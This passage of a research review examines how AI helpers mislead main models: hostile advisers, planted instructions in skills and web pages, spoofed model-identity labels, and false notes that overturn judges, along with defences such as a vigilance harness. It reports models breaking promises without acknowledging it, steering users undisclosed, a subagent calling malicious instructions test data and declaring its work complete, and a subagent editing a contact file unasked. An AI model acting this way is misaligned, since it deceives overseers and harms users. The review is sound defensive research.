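Given how these receivers behaved, a sender who exaggerated by adding the bias would have earned 46 points per round, compared with about 23 for a truthful sender. A receiver who ignored every message would have earned 72 points. Believing every message would have lowered that to 58, while interpreting the messages as well as possible would have raised it only to 77.

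A 4-point difference is half the length of the scale, much larger than any bias that Hasani Balyani and colleagues tested. Their largest bias, 0.12, is closest to the students' 1.2-point difference, which is 0.15 of the scale, so the experiment with language models does not show whether the models would keep giving precise reports when the conflict of interest is severe.

### Senders that learn from rewards

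The language models in the experiment had no chance to adjust to a receiver, but a developer could train a helper on the results of its advice. In *Cheap Talking Algorithms*, Condorelli and Furlan (2023) simulated a sender and a receiver that both learned from rewards alone. Both were simple algorithms, not language models, and their messages had no meaning at the start. The researchers ran 1,000 simulations at each of 101 levels of bias, and each simulation lasted up to ten million rounds.

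Most simulations settled at or very near an equilibrium, and the messages became less informative as the bias grew. With biases between 0.1 and 0.3, the two algorithms usually reached the most informative equilibrium or the next most informative one. The theory therefore describes these simple learners better than it describes people or language models.

The result changes if the receiver adapts much faster than the sender. In *The Algorithmic Advantage*, Calvano, Possnig and Tolvanen (2026) study a learning sender facing a receiver that always knows the sender's current policy and responds optimally. They prove that if the bias is more than half the gap between neighboring states and the sender keeps experimenting a little, the sender's policy never settles at any Crawford–Sobel equilibrium.

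In the simulations, the sender uses the same message for all the highest states. In lower states, it learns to send the message for a higher state because it wants the receiver to take a higher action. The receiver then learns to interpret that message as a lower state than before, and the sender switches to another message. The meanings keep changing, but a receiver that keeps up can still interpret the messages accurately. Both sides do better than in the most informative equilibrium.

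A main model whose weights stay fixed, as in the Advisor Models training loop, would not adjust to changes in its adviser's behavior. Calvano and colleagues conjecture that a receiver that adapts more slowly than the sender would get less information, because the sender would be responding to habits the receiver had already begun to change. If the main model never adapts, the advice might mislead it every time and still be very informative to an auditor with the right records.

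### Broken promises in other games

In other experiments, language models communicated about their intentions rather than hidden facts. In *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) assigned models public promises in six games, such as a promise to contribute to a shared fund, and then let them choose their actions privately. On average, the nine models broke the promise in 56.6% of scenarios. In games with only two possible actions, they took more than 70% of the opportunities to gain by breaking it.

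For most of the models, the written reasoning usually did not acknowledge that they were breaking a promise, so a developer who checks a helper's reasoning for a conflict of interest could miss one. But the researchers wrote the promises, so this experiment does not show that the models would make promises they did not intend to keep.

*Truthful AI Advisors* found that telling models to maximize their payoff had little effect, but its prompts never mentioned deception. *Is Lying an Emergent Behaviour in LLMs?* (2026) found that explicit permission to deceive made models in a sustainability game misstate their intentions more often. Showing the players one another's past actions made this deception less effective.

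Messages can also affect behavior when both sides have a reason to ignore them. In *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents*, Lorè, Zhu and Heydari (2026) had small models play ten rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which each player always does better in a single round by not cooperating. Letting the models exchange nonbinding messages made them switch actions between rounds 45.8 percentage points less often.

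### From a stated bias to a trained one

The prompt in the sender experiment stated the bias as a number, so the models could add it exactly. A misaligned helper would have no such number, but its training might affect which files it opens, which risks it mentions and how confidently it describes them. A main model can correct an estimate by subtracting 12 points, but it has no similar way to correct a summary that omits a changed default setting.

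A learned bias might also vary from case to case. Suppose a helper adds 12 points to its estimates for one publisher's libraries and nothing for all others, and each group makes up half of the updates. A developer who measured only the average bias would subtract 6 points from every estimate, leaving the first group 6 points too high and the second 6 points too low. To find the pattern, the developer would have to check the two groups separately, and might have no reason to do so.

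*Advising or Convincing?* (2026) found that language models giving ordinary advice pulled users who disagreed with them toward the models' own positions, mostly without disclosing this. One model disclosed its view in about half of its critical replies. All the models in the study showed a similar pull, but their positions differed between vendors. The size of the effect in longer conversations is uncertain because other language models judged the replies and the study used only one English prompt template for each way of framing the question.

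*Value Leakage* (2026) similarly reports that a model's values can affect its answers without being disclosed. In one test, a user is deciding whether to leave one company for another, and one of the two made the model. A vendor's helper model might have the same conflict of interest. A judge then checks whether the model's reasoning and final answer include an admission that the conflict affected the advice, only a mention of the conflict, no mention of it, or a denial of bias.

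The models in these studies advise people, but they are closer to a misaligned helper than the model in the sender experiment is, because the prompt does not tell them which way to bias their advice. The studies also suggest that a second helper from another vendor might have the opposite bias on some questions, and in Krishna and Morgan's model opposite biases make a second opinion useful.

The sender experiment also had only one round per state, with no feedback. A coding agent might consult the same helper fifty times in a session and later learn from test results how accurate some of the helper's estimates were. That could be enough to expose a constant bias.

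## How frontier models respond to hostile advice

The receiver in Hasani Balyani and colleagues' experiment was a statistical rule fitted to data on how each sender exaggerated. A main model in a pipeline usually has to decide without such data whether to act on a helper's message. Robinson and colleagues tested how well models do this when the advice is designed to make them fail. In the October 2026 revision of their study, six models succeeded on average in 71.2% of attempts without advice, 30.6% with hostile advice (a drop of 40.6 percentage points) and 91.1% with good advice (a gain of 19.9 points).

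### Three tasks and an informed adviser

The six models were Grok 4.5, GPT-5.6 Terra, DeepSeek V4 Flash, Gemini 3.6 Flash, Qwen3.8-27B and Claude Opus 4.8. GPT-5 advised all of them. The models worked on text versions of three tasks:

- **Web navigation.** The agent follows links from page to page to find a safe download of a free video game demo. The researchers collected the dangerous pages from real scam and virus sites. The agent fails if it installs a virus or runs out of moves.
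- **Online purchases.** The agent reads several listings for similar items, such as used cars or tablets, and picks the best deal while avoiding scams.
- **Code merging.** The agent reads four proposed changes to a code base and merges one. The wrong choice can introduce a security fault.

For web navigation and code merging, the adviser's prompt gave the best choice and instructed the adviser to argue for something else. For purchases, the prompt gave a worse deal to recommend. The adviser wrote one or two sentences and had to give reasons, not just ask for trust. In the good-advice condition, it received the right answer and argued for it. The agent's prompt said only that the agent would see what another player thought it should do.

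### Success with and without advice

| Model | Alone | Hostile advice | Good advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 67.2% | 30.0% | 83.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 68.9% | 23.3% | 88.3% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 73.3% | 25.0% | 100% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 74.4% | 46.7% | 100% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 71.7% | 28.3% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 71.7% | 30.0% | 75.0% |

Hostile advice changed the success rate about twice as much as good advice did, but the rate also had further to fall than to rise. An agent that succeeds 71% of the time can lose 71 percentage points and gain only 29. Good advice produced about 69% of the possible gain, while hostile advice caused about 57% of the possible loss.

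Hostile advice lowered success most on web navigation, from 79.2% to 29.2%. Success on purchases fell from 67.8% to 21.7%, slightly worse than picking at random from four listings. Success fell least on code merging, from 66.7% to 40.8%. The effect on individual models varied by task. With hostile advice, Claude Opus 4.8 lost only 10 points on code merging but failed every web navigation task. Opus also gained the least from good advice, and on purchases it did worse with good advice (60%) than alone (70%).

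The comparison between models is weak evidence because it uses only 4 web navigation tasks, 10 purchases and 10 code merges. Gemini's 75% and Opus's 0% on web navigation under hostile advice differ by only three tasks. The evidence for an overall drop in success is stronger, since success fell in all 18 combinations of model and task type, though these share the same few tasks and the same adviser.

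### Good ratings, bad choices

Robinson and colleagues tested whether the agents failed because they could not tell good actions from bad ones. They asked the same models to rate the actions that the two kinds of adviser wanted, on a scale from −1 (harmful or wasteful) to +1 (safe and useful). The good actions averaged +0.537 and the bad ones −0.473. All six models rated the good actions significantly higher, and the difference was also significant in the pooled ratings for each task.

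The researchers conclude that the models can evaluate the advice but trust the adviser too much. In the theory's terms, the models act like credulous receivers even though they have enough information to be skeptical.

This conclusion is plausible, but the ratings don't fully establish it. The models were asked directly how good each action was, without seeing the adviser's argument. A model might judge well when asked and still never make that judgment when choosing an action. Some of the models' judgment was also poor, which the averages obscure. Opus rated the bad actions only −0.165 on average, so it probably rated some of them close to zero or higher. On web navigation, the good links averaged only +0.049, which suggests that the models were suspicious of nearly every page.

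*When Upstream Messages Override Correct Answers* (Gong, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) provides more direct evidence, from an adviser's unintentional errors. The researchers gave five models the documents or database descriptions needed to answer a question, then added another model's answer, usually from GPT-4o mini. The receivers abandoned 297 of the 2,667 answers they could get right alone, or 11.1%, and the worst combination of model and test reached 32%. These rates include cases where the adviser was right, so the rate after a wrong message is higher. In 77 of the 82 abandoned answers the researchers examined, the receiver had adopted the adviser's specific wrong answer.

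The researchers also annotated 60 reasoning traces from two of the stronger models. The receivers typically cited the relevant evidence and then followed the wrong answer anyway.

When Gong and colleagues relabeled the message as unverified tool output or removed its source, they found no significant change in how often it overrode a correct answer. Reversing the message's conclusion, however, moved the receiving models' accuracy in the expected direction in every combination they tested. The models seem to give weight to a stated answer whoever supplies it, so "trust" may be the wrong word for their response. Persuading a main model that its helper is unreliable may therefore not change its behavior much.

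### Misleading directions with the whole map in view

An agent might also follow bad advice because it lacks the facts to do better. *Labels, Sources and Routes* (Satla and Nagaraj, 2026) tested this with navigation puzzles on 96 maps. The agent had to reach a target worth 1 point within a limited number of moves, and each map also had a decoy worth 0.7. In some conditions, the agent saw only its immediate surroundings and its own history. In others, the prompt listed every connection and reward, so the agent could work out the best route itself.

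The advice in this experiment was a fixed route repeated in the prompt at each step, rather than the output of an adviser model. The prompt did not indicate whether the route was good. The misleading route led to the decoy, but an agent that followed it to the end still had enough moves left to reach the target.

The tests covered Command A (from Cohere), GPT-4.1-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, with 192 attempts per model in each condition. With the full map, Command A reached the target 136 times without advice and 100 times when the misleading route was added, a drop of 18.75 percentage points. GPT-4.1-mini fell from 153 to 127, a drop of 13.54 points. Gemini's result is weak evidence either way, because most of its answers hit the length limit before giving a usable move.

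The harm depended on where the bad route diverged from the good one. On the 48 maps where the two routes began with different steps, misleading advice lowered Command A's score by 44.79 points and GPT-4.1-mini's by 34.38. On the other 48, where the routes began with the same steps, both models scored 7.29 points higher with the misleading advice than without it. The shared first steps may have helped, but the two groups contained different maps, so something else about the maps could explain the difference.

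When the models could see only their surroundings, the misleading route had a smaller effect. It lowered Command A's success rate by 8.33 points and Gemini's by 8.85, and had no clear effect on GPT-4.1-mini. Success rates could not fall far in this condition because the models found the target in only 13% to 20% of attempts without advice. Helpful directions raised success by 73 to 86 points. Giving a main model all the facts therefore made it more capable, but also meant that bad advice could lower its success rate by more.

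### Hints from a professor, a friend and a dog

Developers could protect models by describing each helper accurately if models discounted unreliable sources properly. *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?* (Guo, Pabbaraju and colleagues, 2026) tested whether they do by adding a sentence to multiple-choice questions saying that a professor, a friend or the user's dog thought a particular answer was right. It then measured how much more often the model chose that answer, which was not necessarily correct.

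The models were Qwen 3.5-2B, Gemma 4-E2B and SmolLM3-3B, all much smaller than a typical main model. For each question, the researchers sampled up to 500 answers with and without the hint. On average, a hint multiplied the odds of the suggested answer by roughly the same factor, whatever the odds had been before. The professor's hint was the strongest, but the friend's and the dog's were almost as strong.

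For Qwen and Gemma, even the dog's hint raised the average log-odds by at least 2. An increase of 2 multiplies the odds by *e*², or about 7.4, which would raise the model's chance of choosing an answer from 25% (odds of 1 to 3) to about 71% (odds of about 2.5 to 1).

The researchers then told Qwen and Gemma how accurate the source was. On a question with four options, a source that is right 25% of the time is no better than chance, so its hint should have no effect. A source that is right 5% of the time should push the model away from the answer it names. Both models moved toward the hinted answer in both cases. Raising the stated accuracy from 5% to 95% should have added 5.89 to the log-odds of the hinted answer, but it added only 1.46 for Qwen and 0.40 for Gemma.

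Describing the source as a malicious actor trying to mislead the model reduced the effect but did not reverse it. The average shift was about +0.44, enough to raise a 25% answer to about 34%. The researchers also placed some hints inside a mock web passage and added a warning not to trust them. The warning weakened the hints' effect, but the models still clearly shifted toward the suggested answers. Both models moved away from an answer when a professor said it was wrong, so they could follow a negative hint when it was stated directly.

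Guo and colleagues lacked the resources to sample larger models this heavily, so their results may overstate how easily a main model would be misled. *Reasoning or Rambling?* (2025) found that weaker models are easier to persuade, and that the persuader's ability matters less. Hussain and Nielbo (2026) studied 23 open-weight models with 14 to 70 billion parameters in *Conformity Mitigations in Large Language Models Lie on a Single Resistance–Receptivity Frontier*. On two multiple-choice tests, more accurate models were less likely to switch to a wrong answer that other models gave unanimously, but size made no difference.

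A model that is good at a task can still be misled by hostile advice. The February 2026 version of Robinson and colleagues' study used only Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto goals. Grok 4 Fast solved 98% of the puzzles without advice, but hostile advisers misled it more easily than any other model tested. GPT-5 solved all of the puzzles without advice and resisted hostile advice best.

### What a weaker helper could do

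Robinson and colleagues gave their adviser the right answer, which a weak helper may not have. A helper trying to make the main model fail has to identify the right choice to argue against it. But a helper that favors a particular outcome, such as the use of one publisher's libraries, can recommend it without identifying the best choice.

The February version included a small test in which five models without the solution advised five players on a single puzzle. The players again made worse moves than they had alone, but the effect was smaller than with advisers that had the solution. That version also compared hostile advisers and found that players failed 72.7% of the puzzles they could solve alone when GPT-5 advised them, and 43.2% when Claude Sonnet 4 did. Claude Sonnet 4 often gave helpful hints despite its instructions. GPT-5 was the most effective hostile adviser of the five, so the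 October results may be higher than a typical helper would achieve.

In the October tasks, the agent had to answer with only a letter or a number, and could not run a test or look anything up before deciding. A coding agent in a real pipeline often can, which should make it harder to mislead. But the agent in the purchase and merging tasks could see the full listings and code. A main model that relies on a helper's summary of a web page has less to compare the advice with, so it may be easier to mislead.

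The agents may also have been less careful than they would be with real consequences. The web navigation prompt described the task as a game. Grok 4.5 at first refused to continue because it suspected software piracy, but it complied once the researchers stated in its instructions that the environment was a game.

### The vigilance harness

If models can rate an action but do not use that judgment when they choose, software can make them use it. Robinson and colleagues built a *vigilance harness* that does this in four steps:

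1. It asks the model to turn the adviser's message into one concrete action, such as the number of the next page to visit. This removes the adviser's argument.
2. It asks the model to rate that action from −1 to +1.
3. It uses the rating to raise or lower a trust score for the adviser, which starts at 0.5.
4. It compares the trust score with a threshold, τ, which represents how often the agent succeeds on its own. If trust is higher, the agent takes the advised action. Otherwise, the agent makes its own choice from a prompt that does not mention the advice.

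Most of the protection comes from the last step. Once an agent rejects the advice, the persuasive message is no longer in its context, so the agent does not have to ignore it.

The threshold makes the harness very cautious. Suppose the agent's own ability is 0.7, close to the average in the experiment. A single suggestion then needs a rating above about 0.89 to raise trust from 0.5 past the threshold. If trust moves in proportion to the rating, a suggestion with the average rating for good actions (+0.537) raises trust to only about 0.62, and one with the average rating for bad actions (−0.473) lowers it to about 0.39. Both scores are below 0.7, so the agent rejects typical good advice along with the bad and makes its own choice.

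The researchers also tried fixed thresholds. In this table, each cell gives the success rate with hostile advice and then with good advice.

| Setting | Web navigation | Online purchases | Code merging |
|---|---|---|---|
| No harness | 29.2% / 83.3% | 21.7% / 91.7% | 40.8% / 98.3% |
| τ = 0.2 | 4.2% / 20.8% | 0% / 100% | 0% / 100% |
| τ = 0.5 | 45.8% / 33.3% | 58.3% / 93.3% | 55.0% / 100% |
| τ = own ability | 70.8% / 66.7% | 66.7% / 71.7% | 63.3% / 83.3% |
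| τ = 0.8 | 70.8% / 58.3% | 66.7% / 70.0% | 66.7% / 68.3% |

A trust threshold of 0.2 is worse than no harness when the advice is hostile. One bad rating does not lower trust from 0.5 to below 0.2, so the harness carries out the adviser's plan, whereas an agent without the harness sometimes refuses. A threshold of 0.8 makes good advice almost useless for purchases and code merging, where success stays within three points of what the agents achieve alone.

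Robinson and colleagues conclude that the harness works best when the threshold matches the agent's true ability. That holds for the average across tasks, but mainly because of the web navigation results. For purchases and code merging, a threshold of 0.5 preserved the full benefit of good advice and kept success above 50% with hostile advice. With that threshold, the harnessed agent outperformed the unprotected agent under both kinds of advice.

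In web navigation, by contrast, agents with good advice and a trust threshold of 0.5 succeeded only 33.3% of the time, far less often than when they worked alone or took the advice as given. Low ratings for good links may have kept trust near the threshold, so that the agent wasted moves switching between the adviser's route and its own. This result comes from only four tasks, so it may not hold elsewhere.

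### A plain warning costs as much and protects less

The simpler defense is to warn the agent that the advice may be manipulative and tell it to follow only advice it believes is right. This table compares average results, with the harness threshold set to the agent's own ability.

| Protection | Hostile advice | Good advice |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30.6% | 91.1% |
| Warning | 48.7% | 75.5% |
| Harness | 66.9% | 73.9% |

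The harness recovered 36.4 points under hostile advice, about twice the 18.1 points the warning recovered. When the advice was good, both lowered performance by similar amounts, 17.2 points for the harness and 15.6 for the warning. Under hostile advice, the warning added only 0.8 points on code merging, and it did not help Grok 4.5. The harness improved all six models, by 26.7 to 50 points.

Hussain and Nielbo's results help explain why the warning's drawbacks outweigh its benefits. They scored prompts on how often a model kept a right answer when its peers were wrong, and on how often it accepted a right answer when its peers were right. Every prompt that significantly improved the first score lowered the second. On a broad test of academic knowledge, the strongest published prompt raised the first score by 7.9 points and lowered the second by 15.3. An instruction can make a model more resistant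 to advice in general, but it can't give the model a way to identify which advice is wrong.

The exception was asking the model to reason through the question before answering. This improved the two scores by 7.2 and 9.6 points, but only in subjects where the models could usually work out the answer themselves, such as mathematics. The harness plausibly works for a similar reason, since its rating adds information that does not come from the adviser.

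The harness should therefore fail when the ratings are poor, and the results on Sokoban support this. Robinson and colleagues included this puzzle as a supplementary test in the October version. The models rated bad moves less negatively in Sokoban than in any of the three main tasks, and the warning outperformed the harness under hostile advice. The harness also used more output tokens per action than the warning. They suggest that the warning may be the better choice for expensive models or low-risk tasks.

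Gong and colleagues similarly found that a general warning helped less than telling the receiver exactly where the adviser's error was. Pointing to the wrong place did not help. They also calculated what share of the messages flagged by an error detector would have to be genuine errors for removing them to be worthwhile. This share is higher for more reliable advisers. It was about 66% on a database test where 61% of the adviser's answers were wrong, and 94% on a reading test where only 13% were wrong.

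### When the harness is worth using

When the harness's threshold is set at the agent's own ability, the agent performs almost as if it had no adviser. Its success rate was 66.9% with hostile advice and 73.9% with good advice, compared with 71.2% alone. A developer could get nearly the same protection by removing the helper, and would avoid the extra model calls.

Suppose a fraction *q* of the advice is hostile and the rest is good. The average success rates are then:

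- without protection: 91.1 − 60.5*q*
- with the harness: 73.9 − 7.0*q*
- without an adviser: 71.2

Unprotected advice gives the best average until *q* reaches about 32%. Above about 39%, having no adviser is best. The harness is best only between those points, and by about half a point at most. This calculation treats all failures as equally bad, so it understates the case for protection when one bad merge could do lasting damage, though removing the adviser would also protect against that.

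The harness is easier to justify with a lower threshold. At a threshold of 0.5, the average success rate across purchases and code merging is 96.7% with good advice and 56.7% with hostile advice, compared with 67.2% for agents without an adviser. The harness would therefore do better than no adviser unless nearly three-quarters of the advice was hostile. This threshold looks best partly because it was chosen after seeing the results on 20 tasks, so a developer would need to test it on new ones.

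The harness also handles only advice that recommends an action. It could reject a plan to delete a compatibility layer if the main model can see that something still needs the layer. But if a web summary leaves out a changed default timeout, there is no proposed action to rate. The main model would choose the action itself and could rate it highly, because it would be relying on the same incomplete summary.

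## How orchestrators choose between conflicting subagents

A main model that cannot check a helper's report can ask a second helper, which in theory works best if the two have opposing biases. If the reports conflict, the main model still has to decide which one to act on. *Trust the Brand, Lose Control* (Mao, Qian et al., 2026) studies that decision with a benchmark called TrustFork. In each task, an orchestrator has four subagents, one with a risky goal and three that serve the user. When another subagent contradicted the risky response, the orchestrators still acted on the risky response in 72.0% of cases on average.

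The researchers also asked whether orchestrators rely on a subagent's *displayed identity*, meaning the model name, tier or family that the harness shows for it. A task can change this label without changing the model behind it.

### The TrustFork tasks

The benchmark starts from 30 scenarios, such as a web page, a memory file or an installable skill that contains planted instructions. (A skill is a package of instructions and scripts that an agent can load.) Each scenario becomes 63 tasks, for a total of 1,890, by varying three settings:

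- **Displayed identity.** The harness hides it, or shows a true or false version of the model name, the tier (frontier or efficient) or the family relation (whether the subagent belongs to the orchestrator's own model family).
- **Risky goal.** The risky subagent ignores danger, pursues the aim of the planted instructions, or tries to gain control of the work.
- **Consultation.** The orchestrator must hear at least one subagent, exactly two, or all four.

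The orchestrator cannot open or change files itself. It must authorize a subagent to make each change, and it can check one subagent's claim only by asking another. Many real main models depend less on their subagents because they can read the files themselves.

Mao and colleagues tested a stronger and a cheaper model from each of four vendors. All eight models ran under the OpenCode harness, four also ran under OpenClaw, and four under Pi, for a total of 16 systems. Of 30,240 attempted runs, 27,826 were valid because the orchestrator consulted the required number of subagents.

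### One run from delegation to outcome

In one run, GPT-5.6-Luna was the orchestrator under OpenCode. The user asked it to review and document an installed skill without changing how the skill behaved. The skill contained planted instructions. Luna had to consult two accurately labeled subagents. Subagent A was GPT-5.6-Sol, the stronger model from Luna's family, and subagent B was Kimi-K3, from another vendor.

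1. Luna called A first and gave it the main job, with permission to write files. A documented the skill and described the planted instructions as test data, but left them working.
2. Luna gave B a read-only review. B identified where the planted instructions came from and how they could spread, and warned that they were still active.
3. Luna sent B's review back to A to reconcile. A kept the instructions and reported that the work was complete.
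4. Luna accepted A's report. The skill stayed in place, and the final report described it as verified.

The second opinion was correct and reached the orchestrator, but it failed because Luna let A settle a dispute about A's own work. The user's request gave Luna some reason to leave the skill's behavior alone, but it didn't justify calling the skill verified.

This run cannot establish that A's family label caused the mistake, because A was also the first subagent Luna called, a stronger model than Luna, and the one that already had the files.

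### What the 72% figure counts

When evidence from another subagent contradicted a risky response, the orchestrator still adopted the response or let it govern an action in an average of 72.0% of runs. This average weights each of the 16 systems equally, and their individual rates range from 48.0% to 100%.

Such conflicts may be uncommon. Mao and colleagues list 760 runs, or 2.7% of all valid runs, in which a response kept its authority after a contradiction. If the 72.0% rate counts the same event, only about 1,050 runs reached a conflict, or about 66 per system. This estimate is rough because other parts of the analysis find contradicting evidence more often. The results table omits the number of runs behind each rate, so the 100% for Kimi-K2.6 could rest on a small sample.

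A system that rarely encounters conflicts can still resolve them badly. Suppose that in 1,000 runs each, one system encounters 20 conflicts and acts on the risky response in 18 of them, while another encounters 200 and acts on the risky response in 100. The first system fails in 90% of its conflicts and the second in 50%, but the second acts on a risky response more than five times as often.

The failure rate averages 79% under the OpenCode harness, 66% under OpenClaw and 64% under Pi. But the risk reached the final result least often under OpenCode, in 26.4% of tasks, compared with 34.1% under OpenClaw and 29.4% under Pi. The harnesses ran different sets of orchestrators, which may explain part of this. Another likely reason is that OpenCode delivered more safe reports, so fewer of its potential failures became conflicts.

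The rate excludes runs without objections, although these can also end in harm. Under OpenCode, no evidence contradicted any response in 73.2% of tasks where the orchestrator chose how many subagents to consult, and in 48.8% of tasks where it consulted all four. Without contradicting evidence, the orchestrators never reassigned the work.

### Safer responses that did not decide the outcome

The researchers separately analyzed tasks in which the orchestrator received responses from all four subagents and at least one recommended something dangerous. A safer response was available in 84.0% of these tasks but decided the outcome in only 25.0%. If both percentages refer to the same tasks, a safer response decided the outcome in about 30% of the tasks where one was available.

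Orchestrators adopted an unsafe claim in 63.8% of tasks when they chose how many subagents to consult, but in only 33.5% when they consulted all four. The share of tasks in which the risk reached the final result fell less, by about five percentage points from 28.6%.

One reason is that adding subagents also added support for the risky response. The share of tasks with evidence against it rose from 16.2% to 35.2%, but the share with evidence for it rose from 39.0% to 64.5%. A second reason is that the subagents had tools and could do damage before the orchestrator compared their reports. In one run, a subagent changed a phone number in the user's contact file before the orchestrator had asked it to write anything. Across these tasks, the dangerous action occurred in 42.6% of cases where the orchestrator adopted the unsafe recommendation and in 12.2% of cases where it did not. Once the action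 was complete, the harm remained 96.1% of the time.

The timing of a correction therefore matters a lot. The risk reached the final result in 13.4% of tasks when the correction came before the first action, and in 56.5% when it came afterward. Part of this gap is unavoidable, because the late group includes runs in which the damage was already done.

It is less clear whose corrections work best. The orchestrator still preferred the risky response in 24.0% of tasks when the correction came from its own family, but in only 3.3% when it came from another family. However, the own-family tasks were harder to correct, because the orchestrator had called the risky subagent first in 61.2% of them, compared with 23.6% of the others. *LLMs Trust Their Own* (Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani, 2026) found the opposite pattern in 12 open-weight models, each of which saw seven peers agree on a wrong answer.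 When the peers shared the model's group label, the model adopted their answer 16.7% of the time. Adding a correct dissenter from the other group raised this to 21.4%. That effect mostly disappeared when the models reasoned before answering.

### Why a correct report can lose

Orchestrators also choose badly without an attack. *PARSER* (2026) describes a system in which subagents read parts of a long document and report to a lead agent. In one failure, the lead agent accepted a short, direct and wrong answer although another subagent had returned evidence against it. The lead agent never saw the passages the subagents had read, so it could not check which report they supported. In other cases, the lead agent asked more specific questions and resolved the conflict correctly.

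An orchestrator with access to the evidence could still choose wrongly. Brown, Pahwa and colleagues (2026), in *Grounded but Not Immune*, studied models that judge whether another agent completed its task. The judges could run code, query databases and inspect files. The researchers added one false note stating that a domain expert had reviewed the work and reached the opposite verdict. The note overturned up to 40% of the verdicts that a judge had otherwise got right.

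In 67% to 75% of these harmful reversals by the two Claude judges, the judge investigated, reached the right conclusion, and then deferred to the note. These judges also reversed themselves more often in runs where they investigated for longer, though longer runs may have involved harder cases. In a related test, a note that asserted a fault swayed the judge much more than one that asked it to check for the fault. An orchestrator is in a similar position when a confident subagent tells it "the skill is safe."

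### Stronger and weaker orchestrators

This table gives the results under OpenCode. Each cell shows the share of conflicts in which the orchestrator acted on the risky response, followed by the average score for final harm.

| Vendor | Stronger model | Weaker model |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-5.6-Sol: 48.6%, harm 20.5 | GPT-5.6-Luna: 75.1%, harm 27.6 |
| Moonshot AI | Kimi-K3: 92.0%, harm 12.6 | Kimi-K2.6: 100%, harm 13.6 |
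| Z.ai | GLM-5.2: 77.0%, harm 17.9 | GLM-4.7: 86.1%, harm 34.3 |
| MiniMax | MiniMax-M3: 77.7%, harm 17.6 | MiniMax-M2.5: 76.0%, harm 31.3 |

The harm figure is a score from 0 to 100, not a percentage of runs. A run scores 20 if it ends safely because the orchestrator avoided the danger, and 0 only if the agents actively blocked it. Sol's average of 20.5 is therefore close to the score for avoidance, but it could also come from a mixture of very good and very bad runs.

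The weaker model left more harm than the stronger one from the same vendor in every harness where both ran. Luna's subagents gave slightly safer responses than Sol's, so worse advice does not explain the difference between these two OpenAI models.

The difference in how Sol and Luna resolved conflicts is less stable. The large gap under OpenCode shrank to 2.3 points under Pi, where Sol acted on the contradicted response in 55.4% of conflicts and Luna in 53.1%. Luna still left more harm under Pi, scoring 23.9 against Sol's 17.1.

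Across all 16 systems, how often orchestrators acted on contradicted responses had almost no relationship to final harm, with a rank correlation of about 0.04. Mao and colleagues write that orchestrators did so most often in the systems with the least final harm, which describes the two Kimi models but not the systems as a whole. Low harm is therefore not evidence that an orchestrator handles conflicts well or badly.

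### How much the labels matter

The orchestrators obtained the risky response in 25.9% of tasks when the roster showed true family relations, and in 74.6% when it reversed them so that outsiders appeared to belong to the orchestrator's family. The effect was smaller at later stages.

| What happened | True family labels | Reversed family labels |
|---|---|---|
| Orchestrator obtained the risky response | 25.9% | 74.6% |
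| Risky subagent received part of the work | 62.3% | 77.7% |
| Orchestrator adopted its response | 55.4% | 70.4% |
| Its response governed an action | 18.1% | 25.3% |

The first two rows must differ in the tasks they cover or the definition they use, because with true labels the risky subagent received work more than twice as often as the orchestrator obtained the risky response. The last row matters most for security, and the reversal raised it by 7.2 percentage points.

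Some of the increase could come from the models instead of the labels, because each combination of settings has its own set of models behind the four subagents. In one of the paper's paired examples, the run with true labels used subagents from four model families, while the run with false labels used four copies of MiniMax-M2.5.

*Source Preference in the Wild* (Song, Park and colleagues, 2026) better isolates the label's effect. It gave 12 models pairs of search results that met a user's requirements equally well, then swapped the websites named as their sources. In all three subject areas, the models chose the same item more often when it was attributed to a source they preferred. For GPT-5.6-Luna, the increase was 27.0 percentage points in shopping, 20.1 in accommodation and 14.1 in scholarly search.

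In *Prompted Identity Degrades Cooperation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Del Giudice, Palma and colleagues (2026) asked groups of 9 to 25 agents from several model families to agree on a leader or on members to remove. When the agents could see family labels, they split into camps by label, and they followed the false labels after the researchers shuffled them. The camps did not form without labels. Visible labels reduced the groups' success rate from 96% to 81%.

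These studies concern websites and votes, not permission to change files, but they make it plausible that labels alone caused some of the shift in TrustFork. Song and colleagues also found that models relied less on the source when the researchers supplied a missing price. An orchestrator reads its roster before any subagent has reported, when it has little information except the labels.

### Limits of the judge and the prompted goals

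Another model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, judged the TrustFork runs. To test the judge, experts independently scored 96 runs. The judge agreed with them in 92.7% of runs on whether the orchestrator had acted on a contradicted response. Cohen's kappa was 0.72, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. These two figures suggest that the orchestrator acted on a contradicted response in only about 15 of the 96 runs, while the judge and the experts disagreed on seven. Agreement was therefore lower on the runs that matter most, those where the orchestrator did act on a contradicted response, than on the rest.

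A sample of 96 also averages only six runs per system. *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) argues that a judge's error rate can depend on the runs it reads, so a rate measured on one agent may not hold for another. For example, the judge might be more accurate on Sol's runs than on Luna's, and this test would probably not reveal it.

The judge scored the subagents' individual responses without seeing their identities, but when it then scored the orchestrator's decisions and the final outcome, it saw the same labels as the orchestrator. If models defer to labels, the judge might too. The results of Brown and colleagues suggest that access to the full record would not reliably prevent this.

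The other main limit is that the researchers created the risky subagent by prompting it with a private goal, whereas a misaligned helper would have no such prompt. Under OpenCode and Pi, the private goal replaced the harness's usual instructions for that subagent, which could have changed its competence or style as well as its aim.

The other three subagents were not safe either, even though their goal was to serve the user. They could all read the same planted instructions, and one agent can pass them to another. In one run, the orchestrator asked a second subagent to verify a page summary, and that subagent carried out the same planted deletion as the first. TrustFork therefore measures how orchestrators handle an assigned bad aim mixed with ordinary mistakes. This mixture may be realistic, but it makes the causes hard to separate.

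### Three defenses

Mao and colleagues tested three changes to the harness, all with MiniMax-M3 as the orchestrator:

- **Hiding identity.** The harness gives each subagent a neutral letter and removes the names of models, vendors and tiers from the roster and the reports.
- **Attesting identity.** The harness checks each subagent's actual model against a trusted list, rejects any mismatch, and tells the orchestrator that the identity is genuine.
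- **Verifying before action.** The harness blocks each change to the files until the subagent has made a fresh, read-only check of the evidence.

The researchers scored eight kinds of failure in each of the three harnesses, giving 24 comparisons with the unprotected system. The last three columns list results for OpenCode, OpenClaw and Pi in that order, and lower numbers are better.

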